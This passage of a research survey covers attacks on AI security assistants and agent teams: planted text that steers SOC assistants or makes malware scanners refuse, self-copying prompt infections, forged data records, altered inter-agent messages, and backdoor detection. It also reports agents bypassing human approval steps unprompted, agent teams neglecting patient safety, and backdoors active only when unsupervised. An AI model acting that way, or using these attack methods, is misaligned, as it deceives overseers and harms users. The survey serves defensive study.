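*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf, 2026) proposes that an attacker penetrates an AI system by making it act against its operational purpose through a route the attacker could realistically use. The paper gives the example of an assistant in a security operations center (SOC), but doesn't test it experimentally. The attacker has no credentials and can't change the model, but can write text that the assistant will read in a log, an email or a web page. The attacker has penetrated the system if this text makes the assistant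 downgrade a serious incident, omit important evidence or recommend closing the case.

To test for this, the company first writes down what must never happen, such as closing a high-severity incident without enough evidence and an analyst's confirmation. The testers run a known attack through the assistant without injected text to check that the assistant normally escalates it. They then add the text and repeat the run many times, because a model's answers vary. They record the attacker's success rate with the model version and settings.

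The first run leaves out the injected text because assistants also make mistakes that nobody caused. If the assistant misses the attack in that run, the assistant is poor, and the testers haven't shown that an attacker can control it. The requirement for an analyst's confirmation needs more thought, because Marta's confirmation of the closure didn't help.

### Making a scanner refuse to read

Attackers have used text against AI security tools in real attacks, although the known cases involve malicious code, not SOC logs. In September 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that TeamPCP, the criminal group that released the Mini Shai-Hulud worm, had put extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons in its malware's comments, which have no effect when a program runs. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the text was "likely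 intended" to make AI scanners refuse the file and skip the malicious code below the comments.

The attacker succeeds if the scanner labels the file safe, or if it produces no answer and the software around it treats that as "nothing found".

Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, tested a file of this kind from a June wave of Shai-Hulud. Every Claude setup blocked the analysis. Gemini blocked it through the API, but the Gemini chatbot caught the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the hidden code. These results depend on the settings at the time and may have changed since.

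In the blocked cases, Cohen could see the model begin to describe the suspicious code before a separate safety filter replaced its answer with a refusal. The models that refused were therefore not necessarily worse at spotting malware, and a company that chose its scanner by how well the model analyses code could miss the refusal problem. It needs to test the exact product and connection that it will use.

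Since the worm's code is public, someone else may have made the file that Cohen tested. ESET also found a similar comment in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. The script installed a program that the group uses to deliver further malware. ESET doesn't report whether the target had an AI scanner or whether the comment worked, so the comment suggests only that the group expected to face one. Google expects more groups to copy TeamPCP's methods, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*.

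Attackers have other ways to stop a scanner from finishing. ESET describes a package whose main file repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context before the model reached the malicious part.

A fairly simple fix is to send the file to another kind of check after a refusal, an error or an unfinished analysis. Schneier (2026) notes in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* that many of those checks don't involve a language model and are unaffected by the trick. In the file Cohen examined, a package that supposedly held only type definitions ran a script on installation and executed a large block of disguised code. Either was enough to justify a closer look. The planted text is also a warning sign, since honest programmers have little reason to put weapons requests in a software library.

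If refused files go straight to a person for review, an attacker could upload thousands of harmless files containing forbidden text and hide the malicious one among them. Automatic checks should therefore come first.

### Attacking the person who oversees the AI

Companies often respond to these problems by having a person oversee the AI's decisions. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) points out that this gives attackers another target. The paper analyses a general model of human oversight using a standard method for finding threats to software.

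They start from four things that an overseer needs, which earlier research had identified. The overseer must understand what the AI is doing, be able to intervene, be in control of their own actions and want to do the job properly. An attacker can go after any of these:

| What the overseer needs | How an attacker can remove it |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Tamper with the AI or its inputs so that it behaves in ways the overseer doesn't expect, or shut down the tools that explain its behaviour |
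| Power to intervene | Block the overseer's network connection, or give the AI enough privileges to override commands |
| Control over their own actions | Threaten the overseer, or steal their credentials and act in their name |
| The right intentions | Bribe the overseer, or get a hostile person hired for the job |

The attack prevents Marta from understanding what is happening but changes nothing else about her situation. She is honest, nobody is threatening her, her account is secure, and she could escalate the alert with one click. Even perfect protection of her account would not stop the company from losing its customer list.

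Ditz and colleagues recommend encryption, monitoring for intrusions, tests by a team that plays the attacker, and training in how to recognise manipulation. They also want overseers to have a safe way to report threats and bribes. These are sensible precautions, but the study is theoretical and didn't test any of them. Phishing training had only a small effect at UC San Diego Health, which is a reason not to expect much from training alone. Confidential reporting may do more against coercion, because a threatened analyst usually knows that something is wrong and needs someone to tell.

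### Why reading the summary is not a second check

A second check is useful when it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose an attacker can mislead the assistant about 38% of attacks, the rate for summaries with restricted answers and imitated structure. Suppose also that an analyst who reads the raw logs misses 10% of attacks, a figure invented for this example. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss about 4%:

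$$0.38 \times 0.10 = 0.038$$

If the analyst reads only the summary, nearly all of the 38% get through. The company has two approvals on record, but the second is mostly a copy of the first. A second AI model reading the same log would be more independent than Marta was, though the same false note might well deceive both models.

An analyst can't tell from a summary's style which details the model invented, because they read just like the rest. Manivannan and Alharthi observe that a model that has to fill in ten report fields but has evidence for only six will still produce ten plausible answers.

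Analysts can open the raw log, but they have good reasons not to. If the assistant was right about 995 of the last 1,000 alerts, spending five minutes checking each one would take 83 hours and find five mistakes. An analyst who did this would fall behind colleagues who trust the assistant. The habit of accepting a machine's advice without enough checking is called automation bias. Alert fatigue makes it worse because people who see hundreds of false alarms start to expect the next one to be false too.

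Pandey and Bhujang didn't show their misleading summaries to human analysts, so their success rates don't measure how often a SOC would miss attacks. Some analysts would catch the error, while others would close an alert they would have escalated without the assistant.

Ditz and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that interfaces designed to make people think before they agree can reduce over-reliance on AI. One such design asks for the person's own answer before showing the machine's. A SOC could do this with a random sample of alerts and with every serious alert that the assistant recommends closing. This would take far less than 83 hours.

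The screen could also show the summary alongside the facts that the server recorded. A 40-megabyte reply next to the words "routine traffic" would give Marta a reason to open the entry. Bait alerts would help less because they would lack the injected text, just as DASH's baits lack a backdoor's trigger.

### Approving an action from a computer the agent controls

If an agent needs approval to close an alert and controls the analyst's computer, it may be able to approve the closure itself without the analyst ever seeing the request. Breckenridge and colleagues found that nine of ten models sometimes bypassed an approval step that relied on the user's email, even when no attacker was involved.

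*Inalienable human-in-the-loop* (I-HITL) is a proposed kind of protocol in which a service carries out an action only if a person really approved it, even when the agent has taken over the person's computer. This is provably impossible if all communication between the person and the service passes through that computer, because the agent can read every request sent to the person, work out what an approval would look like and send one itself. A secret code doesn't help, because the agent sees the code when it arrives or when the person types it.

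The person therefore needs a trusted device that the agent can't control. The device must be able to either show the person something the agent can't read or take input from the person that the agent can't forge. It must also be able to either receive a secret from the service or send a message that the service can verify is genuine. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that a secure protocol exists if and only if both conditions hold.

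Their prototype, Countersign, uses a phone app. During set-up, the app creates a secret signing key inside the phone's secure hardware, and Google's or Apple's certification system confirms to the service that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app. When the agent later requests a protected action, the phone displays the exact action. The person approves it with a fingerprint or face scan, the phone signs the text of the action, and the service checks the signature before acting. The agent's computer may carry these messages, but if it changes the action, the signature no longer matches.

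Many familiar security methods don't meet the conditions. An agent with access to the user's messages can read a code sent by email or text. A typical plug-in security key has a button but no screen, so the agent could show a harmless request on the computer while the user unknowingly approves a different one by pressing the button. Common phone apps for approving logins come closer to meeting them, but the service usually can't verify that it is dealing with a genuine app, and other software may be able to tap the screen.

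Countersign also keeps its key where the owner can't copy it. Otherwise, an owner tempted to let the agent approve everything could give it a copy of the key and later blame the agent for a bad decision. If the system's assumptions hold, a valid signature shows that somebody physically approved the action on the phone.

This works only if the service is honest and does exactly what the person approved, the agent has no way to physically press buttons or scan fingers, the company trusts Google's or Apple's certification, and the phone's operating system is intact. Android can give the service evidence that the operating system is intact, though it could miss a compromise that happens after the phone starts up. An iPhone can't show the service whether somebody has removed Apple's restrictions. Skilled attackers can still break into a phone, so dedicated hardware would be safer for the most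 sensitive approvals. The prototype has no way to recover a lost key.

Breckenridge and colleagues also do not address whether the person understands the request or approves everything without reading it. If Marta had received a request on her phone to close the alert as an approved scan, she would have agreed, and the company would have had proof that she made the mistake. The request would protect her better if the service wrote it from the server's own records and included the size of the reply.

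A SOC assistant can also do harm by failing to escalate an attack. Staying silent may not require permission, so the protocol would never prompt Marta for approval. The company can deal with this by keeping every serious alert open until an analyst signs its closure, and by reminding the team of open alerts through a separate program that doesn't use the assistant's summaries.

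## False messages between agents

An approval on a phone protects only the actions that need a person's consent. In a team of agents, most messages go from one agent to another, and the receiver often acts on them without a person checking them. An attacker who can change those messages can mislead the whole team, even if every agent is working as designed.

### How agents hand over work

Many teams of agents have a planner that divides up a job, workers that each do a part, and a checker that reviews the results. The agents send each other messages or leave work in a shared folder or memory, where one poisoned note can reach every agent that retrieves it.

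Agents that belong to different companies need a common format. Google introduced one, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025. As *A2ABreak* (2026) describes the process, one agent fetches another's "card", a document that gives its identity, skills, address and login method. The first agent then logs in, sends a task and receives the result, sometimes after answering questions. The remote agent's owner writes the card, and signing it is optional. According to *We Have All the Cards* (2026), requiring a login is also optional.

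### What the receiver can check

In the stock-keeping example, suppose 900 brake pads are left and an attacker changes the number to 9. To avoid ordering a thousand more, the purchasing agent would have to know whether the message came from the stock-keeping agent, whether anyone changed it on the way, and whether the number is right.

Encryption protects a message while it travels between two machines. But agents often communicate through a gateway, a service that decrypts each message and passes it on. Whoever controls the gateway can read and change every message that passes through it, as Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIRROR*. A2A's logins have the same limit, because they cover one hop at a time.

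A digital signature from the stock-keeping agent stays with the message until it reaches the recipient, so it would reveal a change made at the gateway. But the owner has to give every agent a key, keep it secret and replace it from time to time, which is awkward for software that tends to leak what is in its context. The message also needs a date or serial number, or an attacker could resend an old, genuine one. A signature on an A2A card doesn't protect the messages that follow, because it covers only the card.

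| Where the false number comes from | Encrypted connection | Sender's signature |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker on the network changes the message | Prevents it | Reveals it |
| An attacker at the gateway changes the message | No help | Reveals it |
| An attacker controls the stock-keeping agent | No help | No help |
| The agent honestly reports a falsified database | No help | No help |

Encryption and signatures can at most establish who sent a message and that nobody altered it. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that messages between agents typically lack even cryptographic proof of origin, and that agents often recognise each other by role descriptions in the conversation, which an attacker can imitate.

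### The agent in the middle

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested what an attacker could do by changing the messages sent to a single agent in a team. The attacker knows the team's task but not its structure or its models, and can't modify any agent directly. The attacker uses a language model to read each message meant for the victim and write a replacement. After each exchange, the model judges how well the last attempt worked and adjusts the next one.

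The researchers built teams in two popular frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, with GPT-4o as the default model. They used four structures:

- a chain of three agents, each passing its work to the next
- a tree, in which two pairs of agents each report to a parent, and the parents settle the answer
- a complete network of three agents that all talk to each other
- a random network of four agents

The teams answered multiple-choice questions in biology and physics and wrote short programs for problems from two standard sets, HumanEval and MBPP. One attack was meant to make the team produce a specific wrong result. On the questions, the team would shift its answer four letters along the alphabet, and in the programs, it would add a function that scans the user's files. The other attack was meant to make the team refuse to help.

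Some of the Camel figures differ between the paper's tables, so the main AutoGen results are a better guide:

| Attacker's aim | Task | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific wrong result | Biology | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| Specific wrong result | Physics | 87.6% | 45.4% | 50.9% | 40.8% |
| Specific wrong result | HumanEval | 95.2% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 82.6% |
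| Specific wrong result | MBPP | 96.9% | 90.5% | 92.4% | 76.8% |
| Refusal | Biology | 96.3% | 93.7% | 94.9% | 89.2% |
| Refusal | MBPP | 85.9% | 74.1% | 87.8% | 65.8% |

The extra function was easy to slip in, probably because the program still did what the user had asked for. The wrong letters were harder to slip in, but they were also obviously invalid, since the questions only have options A to D and moving the answer four letters along gives E to H. A one-line program could have rejected them, yet teams still submitted them at least 40% of the time. An attacker who chose a plausible wrong option might succeed more often.

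These rates are weak evidence about a changed stock figure, though, because the attacker mostly sent the victim persuasive instructions, such as not to answer a question because it was risky. The attack was therefore a prompt injection delivered through a teammate's message. More persuasive wording made it succeed much more often. In the tree, the success rate on biology questions rose from 19.5% with the mildest wording to 40.7% with the strongest.

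### Why the structure matters

In a chain, the last agent gets all its information about the job through the agents before it, so if the second of three agents accepts a false message, the third has nothing to compare it with. In a tree or a complete network, other agents have worked on the same question and can object.

The victim's position mattered at least as much. On biology questions in the complete network, the attack succeeded 43.9% of the time against the second agent to speak and 95.3% against the third. The third agent speaks last, so no other agent can disagree before a judge reads the discussion and gives the answer. In the tree, attacking a parent worked 67.4% of the time, compared with 40.7% for one of the agents below it. The comparison between structures is therefore not quite fair to the chain, because its victim was one of three agents, while the tree's was one of six and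 at the bottom.

He et al. also attacked two ready-made systems that imitate a software company. MetaGPT passes work down a chain, and the attack succeeded 76–100% of the time, whichever agent it targeted. In ChatDev, the attack never succeeded when it targeted the two executive agents, whose phases have fixed goals and outputs. It succeeded 45–69% of the time when it targeted the technical chief or the programmer, who take part in writing the code. Narrow rules about what each agent may contribute seem to have protected the system, although nobody designed them for that purpose.

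A company can measure which links between its agents cause the most damage when they carry false information. *MESA* (2026) describes a method that runs a task normally, then repeats it with false information on one link at a time and compares the results. The company could then sign or double-check messages on the most damaging links first.

### Does it still work on newer models?

In October 2026, Lun and colleagues rebuilt the attack from the published description because the original code wasn't available. They used two Google models, Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are newer than GPT-4o but well behind the best models of late 2026.

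In AutoGen, the attack succeeded on every programming task in every structure. On multiple-choice questions, its success rate averaged 60%, close to the 57% average for biology in the original. Against Camel, it averaged 27.5% on MBPP and 37% on HumanEval, down from original rates that were all above 70%. Against MetaGPT running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it succeeded 90% of the time on HumanEval and every time on MBPP.

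Camel's results on the questions ranged from 1.4% to 89.8% across structures with no consistent pattern, and Lun and colleagues conclude that a team's structure doesn't predict how robust it is. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), which gave teams harmful tasks instead of altered messages, also found that the effect depends on the model. A star, with one agent at the centre, was by far the riskiest structure for Qwen3-VL, but structure hardly mattered for GPT-5.4. Avoiding chains is still sensible, because an agent with only one source can't notice a contradiction. But a company that rearranges its team can't assume the new structure is safer without testing it.

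### Has an APT done this?

Lun and colleagues know of no persistent attacker demonstrated against a team of language-model agents, even in research. None of the real intrusions by suspected state groups described above is reported to have involved altered messages between agents. In all of these experiments, the researchers gave the attacker access to the messages.

A real attacker would first have to get into a gateway, a message broker or one of the machines the agents run on. The BRICKSTORM intruders had that kind of access but used it to steal things, and an attacker who can read all of a company's traffic may see little reason to change it. Tampering makes more sense for an attacker who wants to hide another operation or influence decisions, like the attacker in the DASH simulations.

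### Instructions that copy themselves

An attacker doesn't need to control a link between agents if the agents will pass the message on themselves. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, put an instruction in a document, email or web page that told the agent reading it to do something harmful and to repeat the whole instruction in its output. The next agent read it as a message from a teammate and did the same.

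This lets an attacker combine agents that are harmless on their own. One agent reads the infected page, the next adds the contents of a customer database to the message, and a third writes and runs code to send the data out. In other attacks, the last agent leaves the instruction out of its answer, so the user sees only a recommended link.

When agents saw only part of the conversation, an instruction rarely got past the second agent unless it copied itself. When agents saw the full history, copying helped GPT-4o teams less, raising the success rate by about 14% for scams, malware and false content. Copying was a slight disadvantage for data theft in larger teams, because every agent had to reproduce a long text correctly on top of its other work.

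In a simulated town of 50 agents who met in random pairs, a malicious instruction spread from one agent to all the others in about 11 rounds. It spread that far only because it also told the agents' memory system to rate it as highly important. Without that line, other memories displaced it and the infection died out after about three rounds.

Lee and Tiwari proposed a label showing that a message came from another agent. Used alone, it reduced the success rate of attacks by only 5%. Combined with a special character that marked all text from agents, it stopped every attack they tried. But they wrote those attacks by hand, for models that are now old. More recently, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tried 14 ways of injecting instructions into a six-agent system and succeeded 31.2% of the time. Four changes to the system's design cut this to 4.2%.

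### Data that passes for trusted data

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that makes an agent mistake a stranger's text for trusted data, such as the name of a comment's author. Developers have mostly worked on stopping models from obeying instructions that appear where only data should be, and this attack contains no such instructions.

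When an agent fetches an email, the mail tool returns a record with separate fields for the sender and the body. The mail service fills in the sender, but whoever wrote the email controls the body. An attacker can format part of the body to look like a second record from a trusted colleague. An ordinary program would still treat that text as part of the body, because it follows exact rules about where the body ends. A language model relies on what the text looks like, so it can mistake the imitation for a real record, and even clumsy imitations worked. The fake log ending in Marta's alert relied on the same weakness.

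Choi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on products that people use:

- **Web agents.** A product review contained a fake "read more" button with the same reference number as the real "buy now" button. The agent was only summarising reviews, but it bought the product. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser. It failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which gives buttons random references that an attacker can't predict.
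- **Coding agents fixing a bug.** The user asked for the fix recommended by the project's maintainer. A stranger's comment contained what looked like a second comment, from a maintainer, with a malicious command. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all accepted it.
- **Coding agents reviewing a change.** The description of a proposed change included a fake record of the agent having already fetched the code and found it harmless. The same three agents approved the real, malicious code without reading it.

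The coding agents asked for the user's approval first, but they based the explanation they showed on the false data. A developer who reads that the maintainer recommends a command has little reason to refuse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have acknowledged the reports.

This problem is worse when agents work in teams. If a research agent reads the fake comment and tells a coding agent that the maintainer recommends a certain command, the research agent is being honest, and its message is unaltered and correctly signed. The coding agent never sees the original page, so it can't notice that the layout was odd.

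The researchers then ran 108 of these attacks on a GPT-5.2 agent in simulated office, banking and travel tasks, with and without defences. Ordinary injected instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time against the undefended agent, which shows how much progress developers have made in preventing them.

| Defence | Data injection succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Filter that looks for injected instructions | 50.0% |
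| Second model that checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| Planning all steps before reading any data | 40.7% |
| Random tags on the names of real fields | 28.7% |
| Separate model for reading untrusted text | 25.0% |
| Rules limiting each action | 22.2% |
| Strict tracking of where all data came from | 0% |

The filter detected none of the 108 attacks. The second model did little better because the agent was still doing what the user had asked, but with false data. Strict tracking stopped every attack, but few companies would accept it because it cut the share of normal tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

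Random tags disrupted normal work much less, with 83.3% of normal tasks completed. They failed mainly when the agent processed a whole list. For example, an agent adding up an account's transactions included a fake one that lacked the right tag. A false stock delivery could get into a total in the same way.

### Three agents and one false message

A vote, like a second check, helps most when the voters' mistakes are independent. Suppose three agents vote on whether to order brake pads, and each checks the stock separately and is right 90% of the time. The majority is then right about 97% of the time:

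$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$$

Now suppose that two of them rely on the stock-keeping agent's message, while the third checks the warehouse database. The attacker changes 900 to 9 in that message. The two agents reason correctly from the false number and vote to order. The third votes against ordering and is outvoted, as it would be even if it were always right. Ten more agents reading the same message would only make the majority look more convincing. A team that stopped to check whenever its members disagreed would do much better than one that counted votes.

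### Why nobody checks

Agents in a team also check less than they would alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model and with no attacker involved. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions said the program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient. The agents couldn't meet both requirements, so they had to choose between them.

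The teams chose worse programs than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a stronger model doesn't reliably make a better or worse team.

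The researchers used another model to read the agents' transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix it when they did notice. Many treated the problem as someone else's job. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and have seen it in bystanders who don't help in an emergency because others are present. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Accounting for those three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points. The behaviours were much less strongly linked to the gap in the news task.

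Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models. The most reliable fix was to make one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

The same habits would probably help a false message succeed. Each agent would check that its own part was correct given the number it had received, but none would ask where the number came from. A safety lead could ask, but would be a tempting target, because the attack in He et al. worked best against agents that came late in the discussion or high in the tree, where a lead is likely to sit. The lead therefore needs its own access to the original data and shouldn't depend on the other agents' reports.

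### Comparing the reasons with the answer

In *PeerGuard*, Fan and Li (2025) have each agent write out its reasoning step by step and a second agent check whether the final answer follows from it. They tested this on pairs of agents with a planted backdoor that made them answer C whenever a trigger appeared in the question. A backdoored agent would reason its way to A but answer C, and its partner would notice the contradiction.

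The method caught 77–97% of the triggered answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3 agents, even when both agents had the backdoor. It wrongly flagged at most about 8% of ordinary answers, but a team that exchanges 1,000 answers a day could still get about 80 false alarms.

PeerGuard detects an agent whose answer doesn't fit its reasons, so it would miss an attacker who falsifies the reasons themselves. In the brake pad example, "Only 9 are left, so we should order more" is consistent even though the count is false. Fan and Li didn't test messages altered in transit.

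### Looking for anomalies in who tells whom what

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats a team as a network of agents connected by their messages. After each round of discussion, a small neural network trained on examples of attacks estimates how likely each agent is to be compromised. The system then blocks outgoing messages from agents that are likely compromised, but still lets them receive messages.

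In one test, GPT-4o-mini agents in a chain answered common-sense questions while some of them spread misinformation. After three rounds, 46% of agents gave wrong or malicious answers without a defence system, and 27.5% did with it. The figure was 29% before the discussion began, so the system stopped the spread but corrected few of the initial errors. A detector trained on teams of eight also worked on much larger ones. In a team of 65, it reduced the share of bad answers from 51% to 12%. The defence sometimes made results worse. When the attack came through a tool, the share of bad answers among Claude 3.5 Haiku agents in a chain rose from 21% without the defence to 29% with it.

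These percentages include ordinary mistakes, which makes it hard to see how much of the damage the attacker caused. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) uses a cleaner test, counting only the cases in which an agent answers correctly alone but switches to the wrong answer after talking to another agent.

G-Safeguard can act only after some agents have been compromised, as its designers acknowledge. Against an attacker in the middle, it might also flag an honest agent that is repeating what it was told, and cutting that agent off would leave the attacker in control of the link. A single wrong number in a routine report may not look unusual enough for G-Safeguard to detect.

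### Asking somebody else

Lun and colleagues' defence, MIRROR, sends each message over several routes, such as different gateways. With five routes, three carry the full message and a short fingerprint calculated from it, and the other two carry only the fingerprint. The receiver accepts the message if more than half of the fingerprints match. The attack never succeeded when the attacker controlled two routes, but always succeeded when the attacker controlled three.

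That result follows from the arithmetic, so its value in practice depends on whether the routes are independent. Five routes through one provider are no safer than one, because an attacker who breaks into that provider controls them all. The researchers recommend that no provider carry more than half of the routes. Their test ran every route through the same system, so it didn't show whether this is achievable in practice. They also didn't compare MIRROR with signatures, which would reveal the same tampering over a single route. A company that runs both agents and can manage their keys would probably find signatures simpler.

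Another defence is to have a language model judge every message. In Lun and colleagues' tests, this stopped nearly all attacks on AutoGen and Camel, but it blocked up to 44% of harmless outputs in Camel teams. In MetaGPT, it used 35 times as many tokens as running without a defence and still let some attacks through.

None of this helps if the stock-keeping agent is wrong to begin with, because five copies of a false report will all agree. The purchasing agent has to check the number against another source, such as the warehouse database or last week's sales. This takes extra work and catches an error only when the sources differ, so it fails if the attacker has changed the database that both agents use.

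### Letting a message inform but not authorise

Since no check catches everything, a company can also limit what a message can make an agent do. *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) treats messages much as MemLineage treats untrusted notes, letting them supply information but not expand what the original task allows. Discarding suspicious messages altered in transit would be safer still, but the receiver often needs the rest of their contents.

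The limits have to come from outside the agents' conversation. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) studies a team in which the agent that carries out actions needs signed permission for each task and must also pass a separate policy check. The check gives some protection even if an attacker steals the signing key. For the purchasing agent, the policy could be a weekly order limit, set by a person and enforced by an ordinary program that doesn't read the agents' messages. The attacker could still make the company buy too many brake pads, but only up to that limit.

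## Searching a model for a hidden trigger

A company can reduce the damage from a backdoor by limiting what its agent may do, but it still won't know whether its model has one. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, spent several years testing ways to detect backdoors by examining the model. Microsoft published a backdoor scanner for language models in February 2026.

### Why guessing doesn't work

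A company that has just downloaded a checkpoint usually knows neither the trigger nor the payload. If it knew the trigger, it could type it in and see what happened, and if it knew only the payload, it could search for inputs that make the payload more likely. Ordinary tests fail, as bait tasks do, because the model gives normal answers without the trigger.

There are far too many possible triggers to try them all. A language model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which often has more than 32,000 entries. That allows about 3.4 × 10²² different five-token triggers:

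$$32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}$$

Testing every candidate trigger at a million tries per second would take about a billion years. The tester would also have to recognise the payload, which could be a security flaw in generated code that can look like an ordinary mistake.

A smarter search changes a guess one token at a time and keeps each change that raises a score for how suspicious the model's behaviour is. This works only if a nearly correct guess scores higher than a completely wrong one. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) tested this search on backdoors that make text invisible to a model. Searches from random starting points never found the trigger, because the score hardly changed unless the guess already contained part of it. When the researchers instead scored a list of candidates that included the real trigger, the trigger stood out clearly. A practical scanner therefore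 needs a way to get a short list of good candidates.

### How TrojAI built its tests

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Several research teams built detectors, while NIST and its partners ran the tests and trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors.

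In each round, the teams received a set of models labelled as clean or backdoored and used them to develop a detector. They then sent the detector to NIST, which ran it on a second, hidden set on a machine without internet access, so the teams could not examine those models by hand. NIST kept a third set to check whether detectors had become too closely fitted to the second. Later rounds provided fewer labelled examples, sometimes only one clean model and one backdoored model.

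The models included image classifiers, malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The first image triggers were coloured shapes placed on traffic signs. Later ones worked only in a certain position or colour, or tinted the whole picture, which made them harder to find with methods that look for a small suspicious patch.

The first triggers for large language models were too easy to find. They were fixed words or phrases that appeared so often in training that the models would complete a phrase from its first word. The test team then made the payload less predictable. In one case, the model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised a fictional product, often one it invented to suit the question.

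### Analysing weights

Some methods look for unusual patterns in the weights without running the model. A typical detector calculates simple statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight and the spread of the weights, and learns from models labelled as clean or backdoored which combinations suggest a backdoor.

The table gives one team's results as AUC, the chance that the detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

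| Type of model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Malware detection, three rounds | 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72 |
| Game-playing agents, two rounds | 0.99 and 0.95 |
| Question answering | 0.95 |
| Object detection in images | 0.75 |

The drop to 0.72 in the third malware round shows that a good result can carry over poorly, even to a similar task. Detection also became less accurate as the models grew, even with the same data and kind of trigger, probably because a large model can spread the backdoor over many small changes.

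These detectors also must be trained on labelled models of the same kind, which a company with one downloaded checkpoint doesn't have. Detection is much easier if the company can compare the checkpoint with the public model it came from.

### Reconstructing triggers

The other family of methods works backwards from a wrong output, looking for a change that pushes many different inputs towards it. This is easier with images than with text, because a program can adjust each pixel slightly and measure the effect, while text has to change by a whole token at a time.

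Reese and colleagues consider trigger reconstruction arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially for larger models, although it takes much more computing. It also finds triggers that nobody planted. For example, an image classifier that has seen cows mostly on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and a reconstruction method can mistake this shortcut for a backdoor. False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme, though some deserved attention because an attacker can also exploit an accidental shortcut.

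### TrojAI's results for language models and agents

In an April 2024 round, the best detectors from four teams had a perfect AUC on a test set of 12 large language models. The test team later tried them on 12 models whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. In an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, weaker backdoors made much less difference, with a median drop in AUC of less than 0.05.

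Twelve models are too few for precise conclusions, but the result is worrying because a patient attacker can accept a low success rate, like that of Hu and colleagues' rare-string backdoor.

The final report calls large language models a "security crisis" and says traditional detection methods are obsolete for them. It cites the number of possible inputs and the possibility that a trigger is an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, which no list of phrases would cover. The concern is reasonable, but the programme ran only a few rounds on large language models, and some detectors did very well in those rounds. The evidence better supports calling the traditional methods unreliable than calling them obsolete.

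TrojAI had no test round for language-model agents, so its conclusions about them come from other people's research. One example is AdaptiveBackdoor, in which an agent misbehaves only if nobody seems to be supervising it. The agent might check, for instance, whether the user has switched off confirmation requests. Because no phrase triggers the misbehavior, a search for one would find nothing. TrojAI's report recommends continuous monitoring of an agent's settings, internal state and interactions.

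A company that finds a backdoor may still be unable to remove it. TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying the share of the attack's success it eliminated by the share of the model's ability it preserved, so a perfect repair would score 1. The best entry on the published leaderboard for language models scored 0.52.

### How Microsoft's scanner finds candidates

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, get their candidates from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner has four steps:

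1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. The model often writes out something close to a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings to get varied outputs.
2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It places each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, scores the model's reaction and keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
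4. It tests whether any of the ten substantially changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three measurements:

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}$$

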